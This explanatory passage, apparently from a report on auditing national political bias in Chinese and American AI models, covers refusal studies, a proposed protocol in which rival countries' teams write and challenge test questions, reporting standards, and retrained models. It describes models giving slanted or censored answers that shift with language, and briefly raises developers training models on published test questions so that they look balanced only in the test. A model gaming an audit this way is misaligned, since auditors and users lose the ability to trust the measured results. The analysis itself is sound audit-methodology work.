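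Chinese models might also refuse more because they are less capable or generally more cautious. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 of their 145 questions, which covered less sensitive subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. They confirmed that Baidu, a Chinese search engine that censors its results, returned information on these subjects. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often, and the gap with the other models was much smaller. General caution would have produced a similar gap on both sets of questions.

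This check can't fully separate the effects of tuning from those of training data. Censors remove text on sensitive subjects in particular, so a model trained on the remaining text would also do worse on those subjects. The check also can't separate tuning from a filter on the company's servers. Pan and Xu acknowledge that training data and engineering choices may explain part of the difference.

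The release dates are consistent with regulation having increased refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before China's AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused 10 percent of questions asked in Chinese, while the three later Chinese models refused between about 32 and 60 percent. However, one early model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

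Pan and Xu provide more direct evidence of government intervention by quoting a Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign. The report says that BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web text, and that other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The campaign doesn't explain BaiChuan's refusals in the study, which used a 2023 version. But it shows that a government can deliberately shape training data as well as filters, so an auditor who traces a political lean to the data hasn't shown that the lean was accidental.

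Seven of the nine models in the study dated from 2023. The two from 2025 were DeepSeek and GPT-4o, so the study's findings on newer Chinese models come from a single company.

### Newer models and other settings

Ozerov's October 2026 audit for Vals AI found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do. They often answer with the government's position instead, so an audit that counted only refusals would now miss most of the bias. Some answers, though, are openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others.

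Recent Chinese models still refused requests from Liu and colleagues for help with political organising, whereas Ozerov mainly asked questions about China. An auditor needs both kinds of prompt to find out what a model will refuse.

Ozerov asked the questions in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Most models, American and Chinese, gave their most pro-China answers in simplified Chinese, but the differences between languages were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more pro-China in simplified characters, which are used on the mainland, than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Auditors who test models in Chinese should therefore report which script they used.

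Ozerov suspected that models infer the user's location from the language and adapt to it, so he told them they were working for a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally reduced the Chinese models' pro-China lean. The training data was the same, so the change came from how the models responded to their supposed setting. Part of the Chinese-English gap could arise in the same way, if a question in Chinese makes the model expect a reader in China.

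The software around a model also affects its answers. People increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor. When Ozerov ran Chinese models in two coding-agent programs, the models typically refused less often and leaned less toward China. He doesn't establish why, but the programs' instructions may have focused the models on technical work, or the models' tuning may have covered ordinary chat more thoroughly than agent tasks.

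Other companies can also retrain an open-weight model. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, though the original lean still appeared at times. An audit therefore needs to name the exact version, the service, the language, any instructions about location and the surrounding software, and it should test home and foreign models under the same conditions. An auditor who tests DeepSeek through its Chinese app and GPT through a plain developer connection could mistake a filter's effect for a national difference between the models.

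### Whether the two explanations conflict

Waight and colleagues emphasise training data, and Pan and Xu emphasise government rules for developers. The two explanations are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. A simple equation shows how they fit together:

lean = a + b × origin + c × language + d × origin × language

Here "origin" is 1 for a Chinese model and 0 for an American one, and "language" is 1 for a question in Chinese and 0 for one in English. Waight and colleagues mainly measured c, the effect of asking an American model a question in Chinese instead of English. Pan and Xu found that b, the effect of origin, was much larger than c for refusals, but language can still have an effect.

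The last term, d, is the extra effect of the Chinese language on Chinese models. On Guey and colleagues' scale, where negative scores favour China, b is about −0.69, c about −0.70 and d about −0.35. Origin and language therefore mattered about equally, and each had a larger effect when combined with the other. But the equation does not identify causes. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text or tune their models more strictly for Chinese speakers, and either could produce d.

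Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, an American one, in Chinese and found that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99 percent of prompts. Chinese-language training text can't easily account for all of that difference, since GPT-4o was also trained on Chinese text.

The choice of measure also helps explain why the studies differ in emphasis. Pan and Xu mainly counted refusals, which developers can produce directly through tuning or filters. Waight and colleagues compared how favourable the answers were, which may depend more on the phrases and judgements a model has learned from its training text. The effect of language also varies by topic. Lim and Röttger found that it made more difference than a model's origin on issues concerning China, but less on those concerning the United States.

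The Chinese government most likely affects models in two ways. Its control of the media shapes text that developers everywhere train on, and its rules put further pressure on Chinese companies. Because of the Llama experiment, there is stronger evidence for how training data influences models than for how regulation does. The evidence for regulation comes from the law, its enforcement and the behaviour of Chinese models, but no experiment has shown how much of that behaviour the law caused.

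### American influences on American models

There is far less evidence on whether American media, laws or owners give American models a national lean. American companies have clearly intervened to change what their models produce. Besides xAI's change to Grok, Waight and colleagues mention that Google suspended Gemini's images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Neither case shows a lean towards the US government.

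There is even less evidence on American law. The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" sets political conditions for models that federal agencies buy, but the audits covered here don't compare models before and after it. Some evidence suggests that foreign laws affect American models' answers. Osmonbekov reports that when Llama 4 Maverick refused to criticise Xi, its response described criticism of leaders as potentially "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited criminal restrictions in nearly all of its refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia. The reasons a model gives may not be why it refused, but they would be worth testing.

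No study here traces US government statements through American news and training data into a model's answers. The 37-country study couldn't do so because English is spoken in too many countries. Waight and colleagues found no clear tendency for models to describe the American or British government more or less favourably in Chinese than in English, which is evidence against a pro-American slant confined to English. But English dominates training data and can influence answers in other languages, so an American slant could appear equally in both. Comparing the two languages would then not reveal it, just as the comparison barely revealed DeepSeek V4 Pro's lean towards China.

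American influence probably works differently. Independent American news outlets often put their articles behind paywalls, and some are suing AI companies for using them, whereas state media usually gives its articles away. American outlets also contradict the government and one another, while Chinese papers print the same script. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is otherwise scarce in training data. The US government is unlikely to meet the last condition because English is abundant in training data.

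An American effect is still possible. Waight and colleagues examined official vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries and found signs that public health agencies also influence models, so the mechanism isn't limited to authoritarian governments. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that both Chinese and American models shared American moral attitudes. That suggests a broad cultural influence, but it can't show whether the government, the press or ordinary internet users are responsible.

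Researchers could test for American influence with most of the same steps. They could search English training data for text copied from White House, State Department and Pentagon statements, then check whether models have memorised distinctive phrases from them. They could also retrain one small model on news that repeats those statements and another on independent reports of the same events, then compare the two. To measure the effect on finished models, they would need to compare American and foreign models in the same language, as *Cross-Model Audit* does. That audit covers six countries, including the United States, so researchers can also use its method to rank models by how favourably they describe Washington.

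Researchers on both sides have possible conflicts of interest. The Guey study's lead authors work at a Chinese university. Waight and colleagues disclose that two of their team have financial interests in companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Alphabet, and that one accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper. Pan and Xu also own shares in American technology companies. These ties don't discredit the results, and Waight and colleagues' findings are not flattering to American models. But an auditor who mentions the Chinese affiliation should also mention the American interests.

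## Letting rival countries write and check the tests

Readers who know about an auditor's conflicts of interest still can't tell how much those conflicts affected the test. One way to find out is to let people with the opposite interests write half the questions and challenge the rest. No two rival governments have published such a test of AI models for political bias, but researchers and public bodies have tried most of its parts separately.

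### Opponents who agree on a test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a method he called adversarial collaboration. Two researchers who disagree design an experiment together and write down what each expects. A neutral arbiter settles arguments about procedure, and the researchers publish the results jointly, whatever they are. Because both accepted the test in advance, neither can easily dismiss it afterwards.

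Kahneman tried this with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig in a 2001 paper, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about why people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller of any kind, which is impossible. Hertwig suspected that part of the error came from how people understood the word "and". The two tested their disagreement about the wording, though they still disagreed about what the results meant. An argument about "invades" and "reunifies" in a question about Taiwan could be tested in the same way.

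Audits of political bias don't yet involve rival countries in this way. The study by Guey and colleagues has authors in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro but none in the United States. The team has released its questions and scoring method as a public tool, so an American critic can rerun the test or add topics. That is useful, but the critic would be responding to published results.

Even rival companies in the same country find it hard to agree on terms. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models in 2025, though these did not cover political bias. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026.

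### Whether each side recognises its own view

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. A person passes Caplan's test by stating an opposing view so well that people who hold that view think the person holds it too.

An auditor could ask each model to explain China's claim to Taiwan, and then American arms sales to the island, as a supporter would. Readers who hold each view would see pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a real supporter, and guess which one the model wrote. The model would pass if they did no better than chance. If, for example, American readers picked out the model's text in 55 percent of pairs and Chinese readers in 85 percent, the model would be much better at presenting the American view.

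Readers might also recognise the machine by its style, which has nothing to do with politics. It may be simpler to have them rate how well each text states their view than to have them guess who wrote it. Ratings of the human texts provide a baseline, in case readers in one country are stricter than those in the other.

The test works best for disputes about values. Supporters of a government that has spread a falsehood may approve of a text that repeats it, so the auditor still has to check the facts separately. A model can also present both views well when asked but slant its ordinary answers. None of the audits described in earlier sections asked people in both countries whether a model had stated their view fairly. Anthropic's paired requests come closest, but they compare how well its models serve the American left and right, and no supporters of either side judge the answers.

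### Auditors from third countries

An auditor from a third country can compare American and Chinese models without judging its own country's models. Lim and Röttger, working at Oxford and at Bocconi University in Milan, found that each country's models were harsher on the other country. If either government had published that finding, readers might have suspected it of excusing its own country's models.

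Britain and Italy are American allies, and a third-country audit can still depend on American software. Lim and Röttger used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise groups of news articles before choosing their issues, and both they and CEIAS used American models as judges. These may have been the best tools available, but they brought an American influence into audits that looked independent of both rival countries.

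Using auditors from two or three countries with different ties, such as an American ally and a BRICS member, would be safer. If they reached the same result separately, that result would be hard to attribute to one alliance's influence.

Auditors from a third country can also avoid deciding which position is neutral. Buyl and colleagues, most of whom work at Ghent University in Belgium, compared models' ideological positions without judging which were more neutral. This approach suits disputes over values. But on a question of fact, such as whether soldiers fired on a crowd, readers most need to know whether the models' answers are true, and an auditor who withholds judgement doesn't tell them.

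### Joint tests by several countries

The closest thing to a joint test by rivals was a red-teaming exercise in Singapore in November 2024, in which people deliberately tried to make AI models produce bad answers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised it with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit based in New York, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was one of nine partner institutes from across Asia, so a Chinese institute and an American organisation worked on the same test of AI bias.

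According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the participants chose what to test by starting from the categories of an American benchmark for social bias. Experts from each country then voted on which categories mattered most in their country. The Chinese experts put national identity first and gave examples of Western stereotypes, such as that Chinese people have strange tastes in food and bad manners. The Indian experts put caste first, a category that the American benchmark lacks.

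Fifty-four experts then questioned the models under codenames, so that opinions of the companies would not affect the result. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of these flags, or about 60 percent. More than 300 people took part in a later online round.

The exercise covered social stereotypes, not political disputes, and none of the four models was Chinese. Its design also makes it hard to compare countries, because each country tested only three of the models and had its own annotator for answers in its language. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 percent of the accepted answers. The models' safeguards may be weaker in those languages, or the experts may have written better prompts in them. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills had some influence. The next exercise, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming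 Challenge* (2026), expanded to 14 Asian countries but tested for leaks of private data instead of bias.

National AI institutes have also run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes another, which covered data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks by AI agents. The participants named in both came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not from the United States or China. These governments also had an easier task than an auditor of political bias, because they all oppose fraud.

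The United States and China have begun to talk about testing. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular discussions on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They use different names for the discussions. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

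In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But he also called Chinese models "dangerous", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions joint tests or political bias. Exchanging methods could still make a joint test easier to arrange, at least between researchers.

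### A protocol for two teams

The following procedure combines these parts. It needs an American team, a Chinese team and a host in a third country. Nobody has yet run all of it.

1. Agree on the claim and the models. The claim might be that Chinese models favour Beijing more than American models favour Washington. Each team writes down what it expects and which result would change its mind. The list should include several models from each country.

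2. Write questions separately. Each team writes 100 questions, 50 about each country, without seeing the other's. It can start from issues in both countries' news. Each question comes in English and Chinese, with a reversed version where it asks for agreement.

3. Exchange and challenge. Each team can challenge the other's questions for a false premise, a loaded word, a bad translation or the lack of a fair counterpart. The writers can revise a question or defend it with sources.

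4. Keep the disputed questions. Neither team has a veto. If they can't agree, the question stays in the test with a label that gives the objection and the reply. The host can remove a question only for a factual error that its writers refuse to correct.

5. Fix the scoring in advance. The teams agree on how to score refusals, which judges to use (a panel from several countries) and which comparisons to report. Abboud and colleagues did something similar for two parts of their study, the human ratings and the test with hidden country names. They finished both analysis plans before collecting the data.

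6. Put every question to every model. The host runs the same versions under the same conditions and keeps all the answers. This also solves a practical problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

7. Publish everything. The host releases the results for each team's questions separately, and for agreed and disputed questions separately. Each team can add its own interpretation, but neither can stop publication.

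Step 4 matters because the questions the teams can't agree on may be the most informative. Suppose the Chinese team objects that a question about arrests in Xinjiang assumes the arrests were unjust, and the American team replies that the question gives only the number of arrests. Readers can look at the question and decide for themselves, and they can see whether the result depends on such questions.

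### A worked example

Suppose the teams test one American and one Chinese model on a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). These numbers are invented:

| | American team's questions | Chinese team's questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Chinese model | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Averaging each row gives the difference between the models:

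(+0.4) − (−0.4) = 0.8

Averaging each column gives the difference between the question writers:

(+0.5) − (−0.5) = 1.0

In this example, who wrote the questions matters slightly more than who built the model.

Without the full table, an auditor can easily confuse the difference between the models with the difference between the teams. If each team tested only its own country's model, the American model would score +0.8 and the Chinese model −1.0. That gap of 1.8 combines the average difference of 0.8 between the models with the average difference of 1.0 between the teams, so the models would look more than twice as far apart as they are on average.

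If each team tested only the other country's model, the American model would score 0.0 and the Chinese model +0.2. The Chinese model would then appear slightly more pro-American than the American one. The American score minus the Chinese score is −0.2, which is the 0.8 difference between the models minus the 1.0 difference between the writers.

A team that puts its own questions to both models avoids this mistake, but its choice of questions can shift both models' scores. The American team would find a gap of 0.6 and report that both models lean towards the United States. The Chinese team would find a gap of 1.0 and report that the American model is neutral and the Chinese one leans strongly towards China. Each team would have measured correctly, but neither could tell from its own data how much its questions had shifted the scores.

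The gap between the models also depends on the questions. It is 0.6 in one column and 1.0 in the other, so the average of 0.8 is a fair summary only if readers can see both figures.

Lim and Röttger's results allow a rough version of this calculation with real numbers. Count a text as pro-American if it is positive on a US-related issue or negative on a China-related one, and as pro-Chinese in the opposite cases. The table shows the percentage of pro-American texts minus the percentage of pro-Chinese ones, for requests in English:

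| | Issues about China, from American news | Issues about the US, from Chinese news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | +25 | +7 | +16 |
| Chinese models | +16 | −6 | +5 |
| Average | +21 | +1 | +11 |

The models differ by 11 points, and the two sets of issues differ by 20. On the American set alone, all the models would look pro-American. The count is crude, because praise for panda diplomacy isn't really praise for the United States. In Chinese, the difference between the models grows to 26 points, and scores are 13 points more pro-American on the set from Chinese news than on the American set.

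These figures can't show how much the choice of news source mattered, because the source and the country always changed together. Step 2 therefore has each team write questions about both countries, so the auditor can compare American and Chinese questions about each country.

A real audit would need more than two models, and the auditor would also check how much the result changes when some questions are left out.

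### Objections to the protocol

A team that takes orders from its government may act in bad faith. It could fill its half of the test with harmless questions so that models from both countries score zero. If the Chinese team did this in the invented example, the average gap would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. But the separate columns would show a gap of 0.6 on one set and none on the other, which would prompt readers to look at the questions. The protocol also doesn't require much goodwill, because a hostile team has every reason to write difficult questions about the other country, and that country's own team is most likely to miss those. Bad faith would do more damage if a team could withdraw and suppress the results, so the host needs the right to publish from the start.

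Rival teams might also agree only on bland questions, which would be a serious problem if each team had a veto. In the study by Guey and colleagues, leaving out Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, which a Chinese team might well veto, would have cut the average gap from 0.87 to 0.58. Keeping disputed questions in the test prevents this, but the teams could still choose not to write questions on contentious subjects. The third-country host could write a small set of questions on subjects that both teams had left out.

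Researchers may also fear punishment at home. A scholar in Beijing who writes a question about the Tiananmen massacre could lose a job or worse. American researchers face much milder risks, though those who depend on federal grants may hesitate to embarrass the government. The problem can't be fully solved while one government punishes dissent, but the American team can supply the questions about Tiananmen, and the published test need not name who wrote or challenged each question. Anonymity offers little protection in a small team, so the Chinese team may have to challenge every question about Tiananmen, whatever its members privately think. Readers should treat a challenge as a record of what the team objected to in public, and the host should not press anyone to explain. Chinese scholars abroad could write more freely, but many of them left because they disagree with the government, and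 they may still have relatives in China.

Developers could train their models on published questions. A model might then give balanced answers in the test and slanted ones elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the host can keep half the questions secret until after the test and publish a digital fingerprint of them beforehand. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so anyone can later confirm that the host didn't swap the questions after seeing the answers. Abboud and colleagues used SHA-256 fingerprints to protect their stored answers and scores. The host can also compare results on the public and secret halves in later rounds. If a new model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained it on those questions. A company can still read whatever auditors send to its servers, and the host can avoid this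 only with models it runs on its own machines.

Neither country has a single point of view. Republicans and Democrats disagree about Iraq, and people in Shanghai and Hong Kong may disagree about Hong Kong. In the Singapore exercise, the South Korean participants described how views of gender and region overlap with politics in their country, so even a question about young women can favor one political side there. An American team from one Washington think tank could mistake its own opinions for America's. Each country could instead supply two or three groups with different politics to write questions separately. If the scores varied as much between two American groups as between the American and Chinese teams, nationality would not explain much of the difference.

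People outside both countries may have the most at stake. Many of the questions would concern Taiwan's future, but neither team speaks for its people. A Taiwanese group could write a third set of questions for every model to answer. This would add a column to the table but wouldn't change the calculation.

### What one team can do alone

An auditor without a partner in the rival country can still use that country's questions, and doesn't need its government's permission. Guey and colleagues' reversed pairs are public, and so are Lim and Röttger's 36,000 prompts. CAISI could put the Tsinghua questions to the models it already tests and publish the results beside its own. A Chinese institute could do the same with an American set of questions.

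A single team can also settle its scoring plan before it collects any answers, use the same model versions throughout and publish every question and answer. Abboud and colleagues released their prompts, the models' answers, the judges' verdicts and the human ratings. A critic who distrusts the judges can rescore the same answers without repeating the whole experiment.

Challenges are harder to obtain, but a team can post its draft questions and invite objections before the test begins. It can also pay a few researchers from the other country, or specialists in that country's politics, to look for false premises and missing topics. The report should include the objections the team rejected. For the recognition test, the team can recruit readers who hold each view, although people in China may not feel free to say what they think of a text about Taiwan.

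Having a language model play a Chinese or American critic is an easy way to find obvious mistakes. But it is a poor substitute for a real opponent, because the model may share the auditors' assumptions and lacks a rival's incentive to keep looking for a flaw that would invalidate the result. The auditors also keep control of what they publish, which a rival would not allow.

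## Reporting a finding and acting on it

An auditor who runs a fair test can still mislead readers by publishing a striking headline without the figures behind it. This matters more when people act on the result. By late 2026, lawmakers and think tanks were citing the influence of Chinese models to argue for rules on which models companies should use.

### What a report must contain

Readers in Washington and Beijing may distrust different steps of an audit, so the report has to let both check the step they doubt.

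| What to state | What a sceptical reader can check |
|---|---|
| Every question, in every language | Loaded words, poor translations and missing topics |
| The reference point, including any list of narratives | Whether a true statement can count as bias |
| Results for each language and script | Whether one language produces most of the lean |
| Model version, service and settings | Whether the same test gives the same result again |
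| The judges, their instructions and their separate scores | Whether judges from one country produce the gap |
| The refusal rule and each model's refusal rate | Whether the ranking changes under another rule |
| Home models' results, including on questions about the home country | Whether the auditor's own side has the same fault |
| The auditors' institutions, countries, funders and business interests | Who gains from the finding |

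The institution's country is usually enough for the last row. Naming each person's nationality could expose researchers to pressure at home.

*Guided Intelligence* gives some of the best advice on settings. Alex Colville and three co-authors wrote it for the China Media Project with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, and they take responsibility for its conclusions. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows almost no official Chinese guidance, while R1-0528 shows some of the most, so a report that names only "DeepSeek R1" is too vague. Compressing a model to fit on smaller computers sometimes brings back censorship that a developer had removed. Auditors should also start a new chat for each question, repeat questions, and keep the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

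The choice of service can change the result. When Colville and colleagues tested Kimi K2 Thinking without internet access, it closely followed Beijing's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. Moonshot's website, where the model could search the internet, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects. On others, it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. A report that named only the model and not the service could honestly have described it as balanced, propagandistic or censored.

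### Ratios and base rates

Suppose an auditor reports that model B repeats four times as many misleading claims as model A. These invented results both fit that headline:

| | Model A | Model B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 points |
| Second audit | 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 points |

Both models usually avoid the claims in the first audit, but model B usually repeats them in the second. Readers cannot tell these situations apart without the base rate, which here is model A's 2 or 20 percent. CAISI's "four times as many" finding about DeepSeek has the same problem when reported without the underlying rates.

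A few judging errors can also greatly change a ratio between small counts. The first audit used 200 questions and found 4 misleading answers from model A and 16 from model B, a ratio of 4. If the judge had wrongly flagged two of model A's answers, the true ratio would be 8. If it had missed four, the ratio would be 2. The same errors in the second audit, where the counts are 40 and 160, would change the ratio only to 4.2 or 3.6.

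The effect on users also depends on how often they ask about such subjects. If one request in 1,000 is about them, an 8 percent error rate affects 8 answers in 100,000. That may not matter to a company that translates invoices, but a history teacher might ask about these subjects every day.

A fuller summary of the first audit might read: "On questions about China, the Chinese model repeated false Chinese official claims in 8 percent of answers and the American model in 2 percent. On questions about the United States, the Chinese model repeated false American official claims in 1 percent of answers and the American model in 5 percent." These two sentences show that both models lean towards their own countries.

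### R1 1776, a retrained DeepSeek

Companies can respond to a finding of bias by retraining the model. In February 2025 Perplexity, a San Francisco AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. In an example on Ollama's download page for the model, *r1-1776*, the original model ignored a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price and recited Beijing's One-China principle instead.

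*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity retrained the model. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier (a program that sorts text) to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to select 40,000 prompts. Perplexity discarded prompts containing personal information, wrote factual answers with step-by-step reasoning to the rest, and trained the model on them.

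According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, human annotators and judge models used more than 1,000 examples to assess how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. The company also checked that the model's mathematics and reasoning had not suffered. It calls the result "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but describes no test for a new political bias. A model that answered every question about Taiwan with the US State Department's position could do well on the censorship test, because its answers would be neither evasive nor sanitised.

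The China Media Project (2025) wrote that the name 1776, the year of the American Declaration of Independence, implies that Perplexity has freed the model from its authoritarian roots. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) argues that Perplexity has "merely rebranded" the bias. But a patriotic name is weak evidence of how a model answers. A better test would put the same reversed pairs to DeepSeek-R1, R1 1776 and an American model, including questions on Guantánamo and the Cuban embargo. If DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.2 on a scale from pro-China to pro-US and R1 1776 scored +1.0, Perplexity would have replaced one lean with another, while an R1 1776 score near zero would count against the critics.

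Perplexity retrained the model because refusals made it less useful. Experts could also draw on China's many known taboos, whereas the US government has no comparable list of subjects that chatbots must avoid. This explains why Perplexity started with China, but not why it didn't check for the opposite bias. A rule applied equally would require that check from anyone who retrains a model and calls it unbiased, including a Chinese company that retrains OpenAI's gpt-oss.

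### How much of the official line survives

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that developers outside China had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of official guidance, and none of the retraining attempts they examined had removed it entirely. They distinguish "hard propaganda", which bluntly states Beijing's position, from "soft propaganda", which looks like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism or emphasises the government's achievements.

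Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer said that Alibaba Cloud had developed the model and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The Malaysian chatbot NurAI, which runs on a DeepSeek model, gave balanced information in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers typed "it's" instead of "its", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A buyer who tried only the correctly spelled question would have missed the second answer.

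Developers outside China can also add political limits. Early in 2025, Indian companies' models built on DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts about Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable when answering in Arabic. The study doesn't compare these answers with those of the original models, so it can't prove that retraining caused them. They still show why testing only for leftover Chinese bias is not enough.

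The finding that no model was "completely free" of guidance is less informative than a rate. A model that gives a slanted answer 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in 100 questions. The study was qualitative and did not put American models through the same political test. Some of its methods also need a control. To investigate Qwen3's praise of China, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, in which it began to recall what its training had taught it to say about China, and then let it complete a numbered list. The model listed rules such as staying positive, but the prompt already implied that rules existed. For comparison, an American model should get the same prompt about the United States.

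Others are more optimistic about retraining. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, an AI lab in San Francisco, found that developers can undo the censorship. Ozerov, however, saw the lean sometimes return in retrained Qwen models. Both findings may be right, since removing refusals is probably easier than removing every subtle preference.

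The study's main policy proposal is more even-handed than its tests because it would cover American models too. Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies disclose any outside foundation model on which they built their product. At present, one developer can build on DeepSeek and rename the result, and a European company can then offer it to the public without mentioning DeepSeek. The study's other recommendations focus on China because the Communist Party openly sets out to guide public opinion and because Colville and colleagues think researchers have neglected the Party's use of AI.

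### Aleph Alpha's 967 questions

Aleph Alpha hand-picked all the questions in its September 2026 benchmark from subjects that are sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. Jarvis AI reports that the six Chinese models gave balanced answers at most 41 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small.

The headline depends heavily on which model the Chinese models are compared with. They gave unbalanced answers 59 to 83 percent of the time, which is two to three times Claude's rate but seven to ten times Mistral's. The "unbalanced" category also combines different faults, including refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so its users would at least know they had not received an answer.

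General questions that did not concern China usually got balanced answers. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's approach to the internet. Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. Aleph Alpha attributes this to training examples produced by DeepSeek and Qwen models. These made up about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples, or only 0.04 percent, so the explanation needs testing. Nvidia could train a copy without them and see whether the party line disappears.

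Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses, so it profits from doubts about foreign models. Jarvis AI notes this interest, but also notes that the company published its method and sample answers, which outsiders can check. China's political rules for chatbots are a reason to begin with Chinese taboos. An equal benchmark would add several hundred questions on subjects where American governments, or European ones in Mistral's case, have a position to defend. Claude's 70 percent does not indicate how it would do on those questions.

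A European model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked Mistral Medium about camps in Xinjiang. In Chinese, it answered "no" or denied that they existed in 69 of 70 answers, but it never did so in French or English. American models did so in only 2 of 138 answers. Mistral's high score therefore doesn't mean that all its models are balanced, and a buyer who relied on the developer's nationality would not have expected this from a French model.

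### Decision models in hiring and moderation

A "decision model" receives a case and a set of options, such as a job application and the choices "hire" and "reject", and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't hold conversations with users, and software can act on its output without anyone reading an explanation.

In November 2026 Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih reported in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, that such models can carry Chinese political preferences. According to the summary in IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026), models built on Chinese foundation models tended not to choose job candidates whose interests included backing independence for Xinjiang, and were likely to remove jokes about Xi from a discussion board. Western companies' models had the same bias when they were built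 on a Chinese foundation model. Colville also co-wrote *Guided Intelligence*, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

Swapping in other countries would make the hiring result easier to interpret. If the same models also marked down supporters of independence for Catalonia or Puerto Rico, they might be penalizing separatism, or any politics on a CV, and not just criticism of China. Likewise, a moderation test needs jokes about Trump and Modi as well as Xi.

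*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports a test of this kind by the company Hirundo. The test used 496 pairs of requests, each matching a China-related request with one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The score is how much more a model restricts the China-related request, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity's Qwen-based decision model scored 16.0, Google's model 5.1 and OpenAI's −0.2. Perplexity, which had tried to remove censorship from DeepSeek, was therefore now distributing a model with a bias from Qwen.

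Hirundo sells a remedy, a small update called a "Westernization adapter". Despite the name, its goal is equal treatment, which is not especially Western. The adapter reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent in the models where the gap had been large. Leybovich also looked for the opposite problem and found that the updated models had more pairs than the originals in which only the request that did not concern China was blocked. In 298 of 303 such cases, the original had blocked both requests and the update had unblocked the one about China. This is a better check than Perplexity described for R1 1776, but it covers only blocking. Every pair also has China on one side, so the test can't show whether a model is more lenient towards Americans than towards Iranians, for example.

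### Rules for buyers

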